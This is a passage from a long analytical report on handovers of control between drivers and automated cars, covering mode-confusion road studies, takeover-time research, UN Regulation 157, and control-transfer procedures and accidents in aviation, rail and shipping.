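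People expected more of a Level 3 car than of a Level 2 car. After the driver braked, only 52% thought that the driver would be steering at Level 3, compared with 77% at Level 2. When the car asked the driver to take over, more than 90% said that the driver would control everything. People seem to find it clearer who is in control after a request from the car than after the driver brakes, at least in their answers.

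### Sixteen drivers near Gothenburg

A request left some drivers unsure in a road study. For *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) put 16 people who commuted by car and regularly used adaptive cruise control in a modified Volvo XC90 on a highway near Gothenburg, Sweden. The car had a working Level 2 system, but its Level 3 mode was faked. A driver hidden in the back seat took over the controls, and another researcher in the back ran the display. Each participant drove for about 45 minutes while thinking aloud, with Level 3 available for about eight minutes in each direction.

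Three drivers unintentionally switched off Level 2 automation a total of six times by touching the brake or keeping a foot on the accelerator. They noticed only after a while, from the display. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." The drivers didn't understand why the automation had switched off, and they made the same mistake again.

Three drivers were unsure which mode they were in after a takeover request. The car always switched from Level 3 to manual driving, but two of the three had expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using before. Their expectation was reasonable, since many devices return to the previous setting when a temporary one ends. All three cases happened at the driver's first takeover request, which suggests that people learn the rule quickly.

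Other errors were more common. Drivers tried 19 times to switch on Level 3 where it wasn't available. The paper gives the number of drivers who did this as four in one place and fifteen in another. Five drivers took their hands off the wheel at Level 2, 11 times in all, although the researchers had told them beforehand to keep hold of it. Three kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3, 12 times in all. Kim and colleagues count all of these hand positions as mode confusion, which is too broad, because a driver with his hands on the wheel at Level 3 may know which mode he is in and simply not trust the car.

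The sample is far too small to give rates for drivers in general. The session was short, researchers sat in the car throughout, and for safety the instructions forbade drivers to brake or steer out of Level 3. Volvo supported one of the researchers and helped run the study. The drives still show that ordinary users of driver assistance can lose track of the mode within an hour, even when they have just been briefed and have a display in front of them.

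The two displays in the car provide a rough test of whether better design would have helped. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) reanalysed the same drives and explained that one display was a redesign of the other, with clearer cues about what the driver had to do. It counted 25 cases of mode confusion among eight drivers, 10 with the old display and 15 with the new one. These counts are not enough evidence that the redesign made matters worse, especially since the same few people account for many of the cases, but there is no sign that it solved the problem. The paper traced 24 of the 25 cases to drivers not understanding what each mode was for.

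They also describe two cases in which a driver saw a takeover request but misunderstood it. Both drivers thought the request was a warning about the position of their hands. They shifted their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons that would end Level 3, so control did not pass to them.

Having several levels of automation in one car may add to the confusion. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers who alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 made more mode errors than drivers who had only Level 2.

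### Which signals people notice

An icon on the dashboard works only if the driver looks at it and knows what it means. The Gothenburg drivers eventually noticed from the display that Level 2 had switched off. Banks and colleagues observed Tesla Model S drivers for *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* and found mode errors even though the display showed the state of Autopilot. Removing something from a display is probably a worse way to signal a change than adding something, judging by the pilots who stared at a display with symbols missing and the captain who overlooked a blank label.

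Drivers can miss a sound that signals a change of control, even though it should work better than a visual cue because it doesn't depend on where they are looking. The main evidence against relying on sound comes from *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020), in which Wilson and colleagues observed 21 people driving a Level 2 car on a public highway. Drivers often switched the automation off by accident because they had trouble with the physical controls, and some then thought the car was still driving. According to Kim and colleagues, the car marked one such deactivation with both a sound and a visual cue, and the drivers still missed it.

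Wilson's result shows that a sound can fail, but it isn't enough to support Kim and colleagues' inference that a sound would not have helped their own drivers either. Measuring how much a sound helps requires comparing drivers who get one with drivers who don't, and neither study did that.

The drivers in Wilson's study often learned about a mode change from the car's speed. When the car didn't slow down as they expected, they realised that they were driving. This signal needs no explanation, but it can come late, when the driver is already closing on the vehicle ahead. It also has to be strong enough to feel. On Flight 593, the plane's behaviour at first changed too gently for anyone to sense, and by the time the shaking started, the plane was banked more than 50 degrees.

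Less evidence supports vibration and light, and none of these road studies tested either one alone. Some researchers have long recommended using sound or touch to signal mode changes because pilots' eyes are already busy. The same reasoning applies to drivers, but it is based on how attention works, not on a measured effect on accidental disengagements. Super Cruise, the hands-free Level 2 system in some Cadillacs, combines visual, audible and tactile cues to keep drivers attentive, so data from its users can't show how much each cue contributes.

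Fourteen drivers in the Boston area each used a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month, and researchers examined 187 occasions on which the system asked the driver to take over. In 89% of them, the car dropped to cruise control alone, a mode that drivers don't account for if they think of the system as simply on or off. Before the request, 80% of glances went to the road and 6% to the instrument panel. In the ten seconds after it, 69% went to the road and 24% to the panel.

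Most drivers had at least one hand on the wheel within 1.5 seconds of the request, but the share of glances to the road did not begin to recover until about six seconds after it. The researchers suggest that drivers were looking for information about the disengagement or the state of the system. If so, uncertainty about the mode takes drivers' attention off the road just when they have to start steering. The drivers also stopped looking at the centre screen and their laps, so they had clearly understood that something had changed. A driver who accidentally turns off the automated steering without noticing would have no reason to look at the panel.

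### Why more signals may not help

An extra signal helps a driver who would otherwise miss a change of control. It helps much less when the driver misunderstands how the system changes modes, because he still has to work out what the signal means. In Gothenburg, the drivers who kept switching Level 2 off by accident could see that it was off, but they didn't know why, so they couldn't avoid doing it again.

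One warning can also delay another or be mistaken for it. In the last two minutes of Flight 593, the altitude and autopilot warnings had priority over the stall warning and delayed it by five seconds. The crew then heard it for only four seconds. The autopilot alarm kept sounding every three seconds until the end because nobody pressed the button to silence it. Cars have fewer alarms than airliners, but they already chime about seat belts, speed limits and hands on the wheel. A driver may mistake a takeover request for one of these chimes, as two of the Gothenburg drivers did when they took one for a reminder about their hands.

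Training prevents some mode errors. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer of them than untrained drivers. But their own participants had just received an introduction modelled on what a dealer tells a new car's buyer, and that wasn't enough. What a driver learns about one brand can also be wrong for another, as the nine owner's manuals show.

Kim and colleagues would prefer the car to show an explanatory message when a driver repeats a mistake, such as why the system has just switched off. They also want the modes to follow one consistent rule, so that a driver can predict where each action leads. Heymann and Degani, who worked on interfaces with formal methods like Rushby's, likewise argued in 2002 for displays that behave consistently across modes. A consistent rule gives the driver less to remember, but he still has to notice that he has touched the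 wheel.

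## How long people need to take over when asked

A Level 3 car issues a takeover request before it stops driving, so the driver doesn't have to notice the change of control himself. But he may be reading or answering email when the request comes, and he needs time to resume driving. Researchers measure his takeover time from the request to his first deliberate input at the controls. He is late if his takeover time exceeds the time budget, which runs from the request to the moment by which he must have taken control.

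In experiments, takeover times average about three seconds, but even allowing seven or ten seconds can be too short. Some drivers take several times the average, a few never respond, and many make their first input before they are ready to drive.

### From the request to steady driving

A takeover has five steps, which can overlap:

1. **Noticing.** The driver hears, sees or feels the request.
2. **Looking.** His eyes leave the phone or the book and reach the road.
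3. **Understanding.** He works out what is happening ahead and what to do about it.
4. **First input.** He gets his hands and feet to the controls and steers or brakes. Many studies count this step as complete when he turns the wheel by more than two degrees or pushes the brake pedal down by more than 10%.
5. **Stable control.** He holds his lane, speed and distance about as well as if he had been driving all along.

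The steps don't always happen in this order, since a driver can grab the wheel by reflex before understanding why he needs it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites two experiments in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between scenarios. If drivers reach the wheel as fast in a hard situation as in an easy one, how quickly they reach it is little evidence of whether they have understood the situation.

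Giving drivers less time to take over can make them respond sooner but drive worse. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds to take over made their first input after 2.1 seconds on average, while those given seven seconds took 2.9. But the drivers given five seconds braked harshly, changed lanes abruptly and made unnecessary stops, according to Eriksson (2017) in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*.

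Estimates of how long drivers take to settle after taking over vary a lot. Eriksson cites a study by Merat and colleagues in which drivers took about 40 seconds to gain stable control, but the car in that study switched to manual control without first requesting a takeover. In his own simulator experiment, drivers chose when to take over and kept their position in the lane about as well as in ordinary manual driving. Their steering still varied more than usual for the whole 20 seconds he analysed. Drivers therefore seem to work harder to keep the car straight for a period after even an unhurried takeover.

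Recordings from real roads show a shorter lag in braking. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. One of its measures is time to collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit the vehicle in front if neither changed speed. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after the switch was below the lowest in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision fell until about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off, then rose.

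Physics explains some of this, because a car closing on another keeps getting closer until the brakes have had time to work. The drivers were also supposed to be watching the road, and in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had begun to act before the automation switched off. A Level 3 driver who has just looked up from a book would probably need more time.

### What 129 studies found

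The largest meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of that range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one study, drivers had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest average comes from a study in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers had no reason to hurry.

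Zhang and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures how much the average takeover times differ between experimental conditions, not how much drivers differ. Mistaking it for the spread among drivers might lead a reader to conclude that nearly everybody takes over within six seconds, which the meta-analysis doesn't support.

The average is probably too low in some respects. The studies left out of the mean any participants who never reacted. Most also tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers took over about a second faster the second time. A car owner might go months without a request to take over and then get one in heavy rain.

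Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where participants may have felt less need to hurry because nobody could get hurt. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, which averaged only 1.14 seconds. However, many of the people in those cars were probably professional test drivers. Eriksson notes that Google reported 0.84 seconds for its own test drivers. Their job was to watch for failures, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter who is reading would take over.

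### Urgency, other tasks and types of warning

Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model to separate the influences on takeover time. Its baseline is an urgent request with a sound, made to a Level 3 driver who is looking at something other than the road but has nothing in his hands. There is no other traffic for him to consider. The model predicts an average of 2.15 seconds for him, and changing one condition at a time gives these results:

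| Change from the baseline | Predicted average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Request has no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver must consider other road users | 2.58 s |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s |

Urgency makes the biggest difference. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast a driver can take over from how fast he wants to. If he has time, he checks his mirrors and shifts in his seat first, which is good driving. So a slow response to a non-urgent request doesn't show that he would have been equally slow in an emergency. It is just as risky to predict his response to a non-urgent request from his response to an emergency, since a two-second emergency response may have been a reflex.

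Holding a device delays a driver's takeover more than a hands-free visual task does. In experiments that compared the two directly, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average and a hands-free visual task added 0.29. A driver holding a phone must put it down before steering. Drivers who had their eyes closed were 1.19 seconds slower than alert drivers with no other task, but few studies tested this, and closing one's eyes for an experiment isn't the same as falling asleep.

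Sound and vibration each shortened the takeover by about 1.4 seconds compared with a visual request alone. The road studies of mode confusion lacked such comparisons, although these results also come from only a handful of experiments. They also concern drivers whom the car asks to take over, not drivers who have accidentally switched off an automated feature, for example with a knee.

Age had no consistent effect. Older people generally react more slowly, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may compensate by getting less absorbed in other tasks and taking over even when they don't have to.

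Takeover time also depends on which control the driver has to use. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, gave 30 drivers in a simulator five seconds to take over. Each run allowed only one control: the pedals, the steering wheel or a button. The pedals were generally fastest. When two crashed cars appeared around a bend, the drivers who had to press the button came closest to hitting them.

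Only ten drivers per method faced that emergency, so the result is tentative. It still supports the worry about making drivers press a button to switch automation off.

### Drivers without a deadline

Most experiments put the driver in an emergency, with a crashed car or other obstacle a few seconds ahead. Many real requests will be less urgent, for example when the motorway exit is coming up. Eriksson studied these unhurried takeovers and also published the results with Neville Stanton as *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*.

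In one study, 26 people used a driving simulator at 70 miles an hour. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a recorded voice and an icon prompted them either to take control or to give it back, and they had been told to comply only when they felt safe. Later, 12 other people did the same in a Tesla Model S on English motorways.

| Condition | Median | Width of the middle half of responses | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
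| Simulator, no other task | 4.6 s | 1.6 s | 25.8 s |
| Simulator, reading a magazine | 6.1 s | 2.4 s | 21.0 s |
| Motorway, no other task | 3.1 s | 1.2 s | 15.4 s |

Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median. The drivers on the motorway were faster, but the environment is not the only possible explanation. They had all taken extra driver training for insurance reasons, and they switched the automation off with a stalk or the normal controls instead of a touchscreen.

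One of the slowest drivers had nothing to do except watch the road, yet took more than 25 seconds to take over. The reason isn't clear from the published figures, and he may have been waiting for a moment that felt safe. We therefore can't use these times to estimate how many drivers would miss a deadline. But a car that made a non-urgent request and gave up control ten seconds later would sometimes do so too soon.

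Eriksson concludes that designers should plan for the range of drivers rather than the average, and suggests covering the 5th to the 95th percentile. Designers use that convention to fit seats and controls to people of different sizes. It is too lax for takeovers if it is dangerous for the automation to give up control before the driver has taken over, because allowing only the 95th-percentile time leaves one driver in twenty late.

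### When the car gives no warning

DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a test-track experiment on what happens when automation fails without issuing a takeover request. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, ran the experiment with the Technical University of Dresden.

The 49 participants were between 18 and 56 years old and had never used a highly automated car. They believed this one was driving itself, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering with a joystick, hidden behind a low partition. The participants read, worked on email or did something else of their choice. After several quiet laps, some received a request to take over with the message "sensor malfunction", while others got a false alarm with no apparent cause. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly towards the oncoming lane without warning.

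When the request was clear, participants had their hands on the wheel and were ready to take over after 5.1 seconds on average. Four people never tried to take control. When the car drifted silently, nobody took over safely and in time. Six people took over a little late, with the car already partly in the oncoming lane, and 40 were too late or didn't react at all. DEKRA doesn't say what happened to the other three of the 49 participants.

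The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing warning, because the silent drift always came second and a slow drift is harder to recognise than a message about a broken sensor. The order could have affected the result in either direction. People looked at the road and the controls more after a false alarm (44% of the time, up from 35%), which should have helped them catch the drift. But the first event may also have taught them to expect a warning whenever they needed to take over.

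None of this is likely to explain the whole gap between "most people responded" and "nobody responded in time", so the direction of the result is believable, though its exact size is not reliable.

The 5.1 seconds is the time until participants had their hands on the wheel, so their first steering or braking input may have come later. DEKRA doesn't say how many of the 49 participants received the clear request instead of the false alarm. The failure rate was roughly one in six if the four who never tried to take over all came from a group of about 25, or one in twelve if they came from the whole sample.

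For Level 3, the silent drift matters mainly because it shows the limits of using the driver as a backup. A driver who is allowed to look away can respond to a failure the car has detected, but he can't be relied on to catch one it has missed.

### How many drivers would be late

Published averages don't state how many drivers would miss a given budget, but a simple model can estimate it. Takeover times can't be negative, and they have a long tail on the slow side. A lognormal distribution has this shape: the logarithm of the takeover time follows the familiar bell curve. If the published mean is $m$ and the standard deviation among drivers is $s$, the two parameters of the curve are

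$$\sigma^2=\ln\!\left(1+\frac{s^2}{m^2}\right),\qquad \mu=\ln m-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the share of drivers whose takeover time $T$ exceeds a budget of $b$ seconds is

$$P(T>b)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln b-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve.

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, listed in a review by Liang and colleagues, drivers were reading when a sound and a visual signal asked them to take over in a non-urgent situation. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds, which gives $\sigma = 0.469$ and $\mu = 1.174$. For a budget of seven seconds, the fraction in brackets is 1.65, and 5% of the bell curve lies above that value.

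The table repeats the calculation for three budgets and adds some variations. The third row is a hypothetical case in which drivers have the same average but differ from each other twice as much. The last row assumes that 8% of people never respond, as with DEKRA's four out of 49.

| Drivers | Mean | Standard deviation | Miss 4 s | Miss 7 s | Miss 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, reading | 3.61 s | 1.79 s | 33% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
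| Older, reading | 4.33 s | 1.84 s | 50% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Invented: same mean as younger, twice the spread | 3.61 s | 3.58 s | 30% | 11% | 5.0% |
| Younger, but 8% never respond | 3.61 s (those who respond) | 1.79 s | 38% | 13% | 8.9% |

The average takeover time strongly affects how many drivers miss a four-second budget, because the two are close, but it has much less effect at ten seconds. The older drivers are 0.7 seconds slower on average than the younger ones, which raises the share who miss a ten-second budget from 0.8% to 1.2%. Doubling the spread of takeover times without changing the average raises that share to 5%, even though slightly fewer drivers then miss the four-second budget.

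The people who never respond matter most of all. If $q$ is their share, the total share of late drivers is

$$q+(1-q)\,P(T>b)$$

No increase in $b$ can push this below $q$. Lengthening the budget from seven to ten seconds gives most of the slow readers enough time, but it doesn't help people who didn't hear the request, misunderstood it or fell asleep. Studies usually leave these non-responders out of the mean, so they would report 3.61 seconds for both the first row and the last.

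The lognormal curve also seems to underestimate how often drivers respond very slowly. When fitted to the median and the middle half of Eriksson's motorway results, it gives a chance of less than one in a hundred million that a takeover lasts 15.4 seconds or more. Yet one of his 12 drivers took that long, in a study with at most about 150 takeovers. Very slow responses probably come from a different process than ordinary ones. Most drivers hear the request and act, but occasionally one waits, hesitates or doesn't realise he needs to do anything. A curve fitted to typical responses can't predict how often that happens, so the 0.8% in the table is best read as a minimum.

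### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, sets a legal time budget for taking over. It came into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. The first version covered speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour. Since January 2023, an amended version has allowed speeds up to 130 and included provisions for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

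The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. A transfer under its rules goes like this:

1. The car recognises that it is approaching a limit, or that something has failed, and issues the demand.
2. The car keeps driving while it waits.
3. The driver takes control by steering, braking or switching the system off. The off switch has to resist accidental use, for example by requiring a double press or two simultaneous inputs, and a push on the wheel overrides the steering only above a threshold meant to exclude unintentional contact.
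4. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it starts, though a severe failure can justify stopping at once.

The protection in step 3 is meant to prevent accidental overrides like those in the Tesla crashes. Carmakers have some freedom in how they carry out the rest. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) compares the three systems on sale in August 2025. In a Mercedes, the demand comes with messages on two screens, red lights on the steering wheel, a chime and a tightening seat belt. If the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds, the car switches on its hazard lights, stops in its lane and contacts the emergency services. BMW's system also stops in its lane. Honda's can first move to the outermost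 lane or, if there is one, the hard shoulder.

The seven seconds in a typical experiment end when the car reaches a crashed vehicle, whereas the ten seconds in the regulation end with the car starting to slow down, and the driver can still take over while it does. A driver who needs 15 seconds therefore isn't necessarily in danger, and if the driver never responds, the car stops by itself. Stopping in a live motorway lane has its own risks, especially when the traffic behind is moving at 130 km/h, but it is much better than the automation switching off with nobody driving.

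Ten seconds is long enough for most awake drivers to make their first input. It is more than three times the average in the meta-analysis and about twice the time DEKRA's participants took to get their hands on the wheel. Eriksson's magazine readers were the least hurried drivers in the evidence, and under the lognormal curve about 4% of their takeovers take longer than ten seconds and 31% take longer than seven. Those drivers had no deadline, and some would surely have been quicker if their seat belts had tightened.

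Researchers' own recommendations point to a similar figure, but they are weaker support than they appear. Liang and colleagues list 11 studies that suggested budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. In the ten that also reported takeover times, drivers needed 2.65 seconds on average and the suggested budgets left another 6 seconds, for a total of a little under nine. But in eight of the 11 studies, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, or longer. A study that tests only four and seven seconds, for example, can't show that seven is enough, even if drivers do better with it.

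Ten seconds seems less likely to be enough for a driver to understand the road situation. Hua and colleagues judge that it is often enough when the driver has been doing something undemanding, but that sudden obstacles, city traffic or a deeply absorbing task may require more time. Under the rule that shuts off the car's own screens, a driver may still be holding a phone or a book, and handheld objects slow people down most.

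Higher speeds also make ten seconds' notice harder to give. A car covers 167 metres in that time at 60 kilometres an hour and 361 metres at 130. At the higher speed, it can still give that much notice of a motorway exit on its map, but not of an obstacle that its sensors detect 200 metres ahead, so it has to brake or steer around the obstacle itself.

Liang and colleagues would replace fixed budgets with adaptive ones. The car would predict how long this particular driver needs, from signs such as where he is looking and how dense the traffic is, and then add a buffer:

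$$\text{time budget}=\text{predicted takeover time}+\text{buffer}$$

Adapting the time budget to the driver makes sense for planned takeovers, where the car can choose when to ask. If it asks much too early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm. The harder problem is predicting how much time each driver needs. Typical drivers are easy to predict but are rarely late, and averages are least accurate for the drivers who need extra time. An adaptive budget would therefore still need a legal minimum and a stopping manoeuvre as a fallback.

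The stopping manoeuvre does not protect a driver who responds too soon. Suppose he looks up in the ninth second, sees red lights, grabs the wheel and switches the system off before he has taken in the road. If he had done nothing, the car would have slowed down and given him more time, but it doesn't because he met the deadline. Even a spoken "ready" would not prove that he had seen what was ahead.

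## How pilots, ship crews and train drivers confirm who has control

Pilots also require more than a single "ready" when handing over control. A training aircraft has two sets of controls, and the instructor and the student may both have their hands on them. Numerous accidents have happened because two pilots misunderstood which of them was flying, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration circular *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995).

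### The three-step exchange

The FAA recommends that an instructor handing over control say, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats, "You have the flight controls." The FAA also recommends looking to check that the other person has them. To hand control back, the two swap roles, and the student keeps flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls."

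Each sentence seems to prevent a different failure, as long as the pilot giving up control keeps flying until he hears the acceptance. The FAA doesn't explain the sentences one by one.

| Sentence | Failure it prevents | Who is flying if the other person doesn't hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | The instructor lets go silently, and the student thinks the demonstration is still going on. | The instructor |
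| Acceptance | The instructor lets go although the student never heard the offer. | Both |
| Repeat | The student can't tell whether the instructor heard him and has let go. | The student, who may think the instructor is still helping |

If any one sentence of the pilots' handover exchange is lost, someone is still flying the aircraft. By also checking visually, the instructor can catch a student who says he has the controls out of politeness but still has his hands in his lap.

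Having two people on the controls is safer than having none, but it can also be dangerous. On Flight 593, it helped hide the moment when the autopilot disengaged. The FAA warns that anxious students can be "incredibly strong", so an instructor who needs to rescue the aircraft shouldn't have to fight a student for control. In that situation, the instructor takes the controls without waiting for an answer and calmly announces, "I have the flight controls."

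Navy Flight Manuals' *Assuming Control of the Aircraft* describes a similar three-way exchange for US Navy pilots, who must use the word "controls" and never "it". "I've got it" could mean that a pilot has control of the aircraft or that he has spotted another plane. Navy pilots use the same procedure on every type of aircraft because they will fly with many people they don't know.

The FAA calls its procedure for exchanging control "proven" but gives no accident figures comparing pilots who use it with pilots who don't. The FAA's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* now contains nearly the same text. The reasons to trust the procedure are therefore its long use and its logic, which is easy to check.

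### Acknowledgements in European train control

A train driver can't confirm who has control by talking to his equipment, so he presses a button. The European Train Control System (ETCS) sets how far a train may go and supervises its speed. In its "on sight" mode, the track ahead may be occupied, so the driver is responsible for checking it and must go slowly enough to stop within the distance he can see.

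The European Railway Agency's *On Sight (OS)*, part of a handbook for drivers, sets out how a train enters this mode:

1. As the train approaches the on-sight area, a symbol on the display asks the driver to acknowledge the new mode.
2. If he acknowledges, the mode changes. If he doesn't, it changes anyway when the train reaches the area.
3. If he still hasn't acknowledged five seconds after the change, the system applies the service brake, which is the train's ordinary brake.
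4. Acknowledging releases the brake, unless something else triggered it. A train that comes in too fast may brake at once, whatever the driver presses.

The driver's press is evidence that he has noticed his new duty, and the train brakes if he doesn't press. The press isn't consent, because he can't refuse the mode when there may be another train ahead. A train at 40 kilometres an hour travels 56 metres in five seconds, so it helps that the request normally appears before the area begins.

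Other changes in ETCS wait for the driver. The system enters reversing mode only after the driver acknowledges it, presumably because a train that isn't yet backing up can safely stay as it is. The operating rules of the European Union Agency for Railways (2022) also provide for a request that the driver acknowledge "staff responsible" mode before the train sets off.

ETCS also has levels, which differ in how the track and the train communicate. The agency's handbook pages on *Degraded situations (DEG)* describe a train that moves into level 1 or 2 without having accepted permission to proceed. ETCS then "trips" the train, braking it to a stop. The consequence is harsher than for a late button press because the permission itself is missing.

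### The USS John S. McCain

US destroyers with a touch-screen navigation system had a safeguard much like the three-step exchange. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moved from one station to another only after sailors at both had pressed buttons. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the system for ProPublica, reported that a backup mode let one station take the steering alone. This was meant to let sailors elsewhere steer without waiting for anyone's approval if an attack destroyed the bridge.

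Alfredo Sanchez, captain of the John S. McCain, had stopped trusting the system after months of mostly false alarms, and he often ran it in backup mode. It was in backup mode before dawn on 21 August 2017, as the ship approached Singapore through one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. A young helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was handling both steering and speed and seemed flustered, so Sanchez ordered him to keep the steering and pass control of the speed to Dontrius Mitchell at the next station, the lee helm.

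Control of the steering also passed to Mitchell's station. Bordeaux turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he called out that he had lost steering. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the steering worked throughout, but Mitchell didn't know he had control of it. Both screens showed which station was in control in a small box of green text.

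The ship needed some right rudder to hold its course, and it began to turn left because nobody was applying any. The crew were also transferring the speed controls one propeller at a time, and in the process the two propellers stopped working as a linked pair. When Mitchell obeyed an order to slow down, only the left propeller slowed, which tightened the turn. The ship hit the tanker Alnic MC three minutes and 19 seconds after Bordeaux's call. Ten sailors died, and 48 were injured.

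Nobody knows for certain how steering control moved. The NTSB considered a one-sided transfer from the lee helm likely, according to its findings as reproduced in PassageMaker. Bordeaux, Mitchell and the sailor supervising them all denied touching anything that could have caused it. Investigators ruled out a malfunction because they found none in the system's logs.

The NTSB also found that pressing an emergency override button would have restored steering control and probably prevented the collision. The crew didn't press it. They were trying to find out why the steering had failed, when it would have been more useful to check who had control of it.

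People still disagree about how much to blame the design. The NTSB found that the probable cause was poor oversight by the Navy, which led to inadequate training and procedures. It listed the backup mode as a contributing factor and found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely. A Navy spokesman said the system had not played a major role. That is hard to accept, because the crew were running the system without the two-button safeguard, which existed to stop this kind of transfer. But training mattered too. The ship's written procedures didn't explain how to move control between stations, and a crew that had practised doing so would have been more likely to look at the green text.

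Making the transfer harder to trigger would prevent only some errors. On 17 March 2024 the supply vessel Jack Edwards was heading for a port in Guyana with faulty steering. To take control at another console on its bridge, a crew member had to press a takeover button twice, choose takeover on a touch screen, or lift a cover and press an emergency button. The chief mate was steering at the forward console when the second mate went to the aft one to start thrusters. Steering and engine control moved to the aft console for 57 seconds, the vessel swung across the channel, and a cargo ship struck it. The NTSB's *Collision between Offshore Supply Vessel Jack Edwards and Cargo Vessel Julie C* (2025) concludes that the second mate probably pressed takeover deliberately without understanding what it did.

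Regulation 157 gives a double press as one way to protect a car's off switch. A double press keeps an accidental bump from triggering the switch, but it doesn't stop someone who presses the button on purpose and is wrong about what it does. On the Jack Edwards, only the person taking control had to act, so the chief mate had no chance to say that he was still steering.

### The Predator crash near Nogales

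Even when two people agree about who has control, a handover can cause a crash if the new controls are set differently from the old ones. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, though nobody on the ground was hurt. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) traces the crash to the setting of one lever.

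The ground station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a second person used the other to operate the camera. The same lever did a different job at each console:

| Lever position | At the console flying the drone | At the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open | Iris opens wider |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Iris locked |
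| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Iris narrows |

When the pilot's console froze, he switched control to the camera operator's console, as the design allowed. A checklist required him to match the levers on the two consoles first, but he didn't consult it. The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle, which locked the camera's iris. When control transferred, that same position became a command to shut off the fuel.

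The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but didn't know why. The second console wasn't showing engine data on its main display, and the system used the same alarm tone for every fault. He couldn't tell whether this console had frozen too. He sent the drone onto its automatic route for a lost connection, but without engine power it sank until the ground station could no longer reach it. The NTSB thought he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly. A Coast Guard crew had done so in July 2004, after a similar drone lost its fuel in the same way.

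The three-step exchange would not have saved the Predator, because the pilot knew he was in control. He needed a check on the settings. If $x_i$ is the setting of control $i$ at the old station and $y_i$ is its setting at the new one, then at the moment of transfer the command jumps by

$$\Delta_i = y_i - x_i$$

and a safe rule is to allow the transfer only when $|\Delta_i|$ is below some small tolerance for every control that matters. For a fuel valve, the tolerance is zero. After the crash, a proposed design change would have blocked transfers between the consoles while their levers disagreed, though in October 2007 the NTSB still lacked the details it needed to assess this.

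The McCain had the same problem in the minutes before its collision. According to the Naval Safety Command, the crew transferred steering to a station at the back of the ship, where an existing setting swung the rudder hard left as soon as that station took control.

Blocking every mismatched transfer could also be dangerous, because people often change stations after the first one has failed. The system should show which lever doesn't match, so that the operator can move it in a second or two, and include an emergency override. Matching the lever positions isn't always enough. On the McCain, the link between the propellers also had to be kept during the transfer, but it was lost.

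In a car, the steering wheel usually turns with the automation, so it's already at the right angle when the driver takes hold. But a driver who takes over at 70 miles an hour with both feet on the floor starts with the accelerator fully up, and the car begins to slow unless he presses it.

### Active confirmation and veto windows

All of these procedures need a rule for what happens when the person does not respond. Under active confirmation, the change happens only if the person agrees, so silence means no. With a veto window, the system announces the change and makes it unless the person objects.

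| Procedure | What happens if the person doesn't respond |
|---|---|
| Three-step exchange | The pilot offering control keeps flying. |
| McCain, normal mode | Steering stays at the same station. |
| McCain, backup mode | Steering can move anyway, because nobody at the old station has to agree. |
| ETCS, entering on-sight mode | The mode changes, and the train brakes after five seconds. |
| Lane change by the system under Regulation 171 | The car changes lane. |

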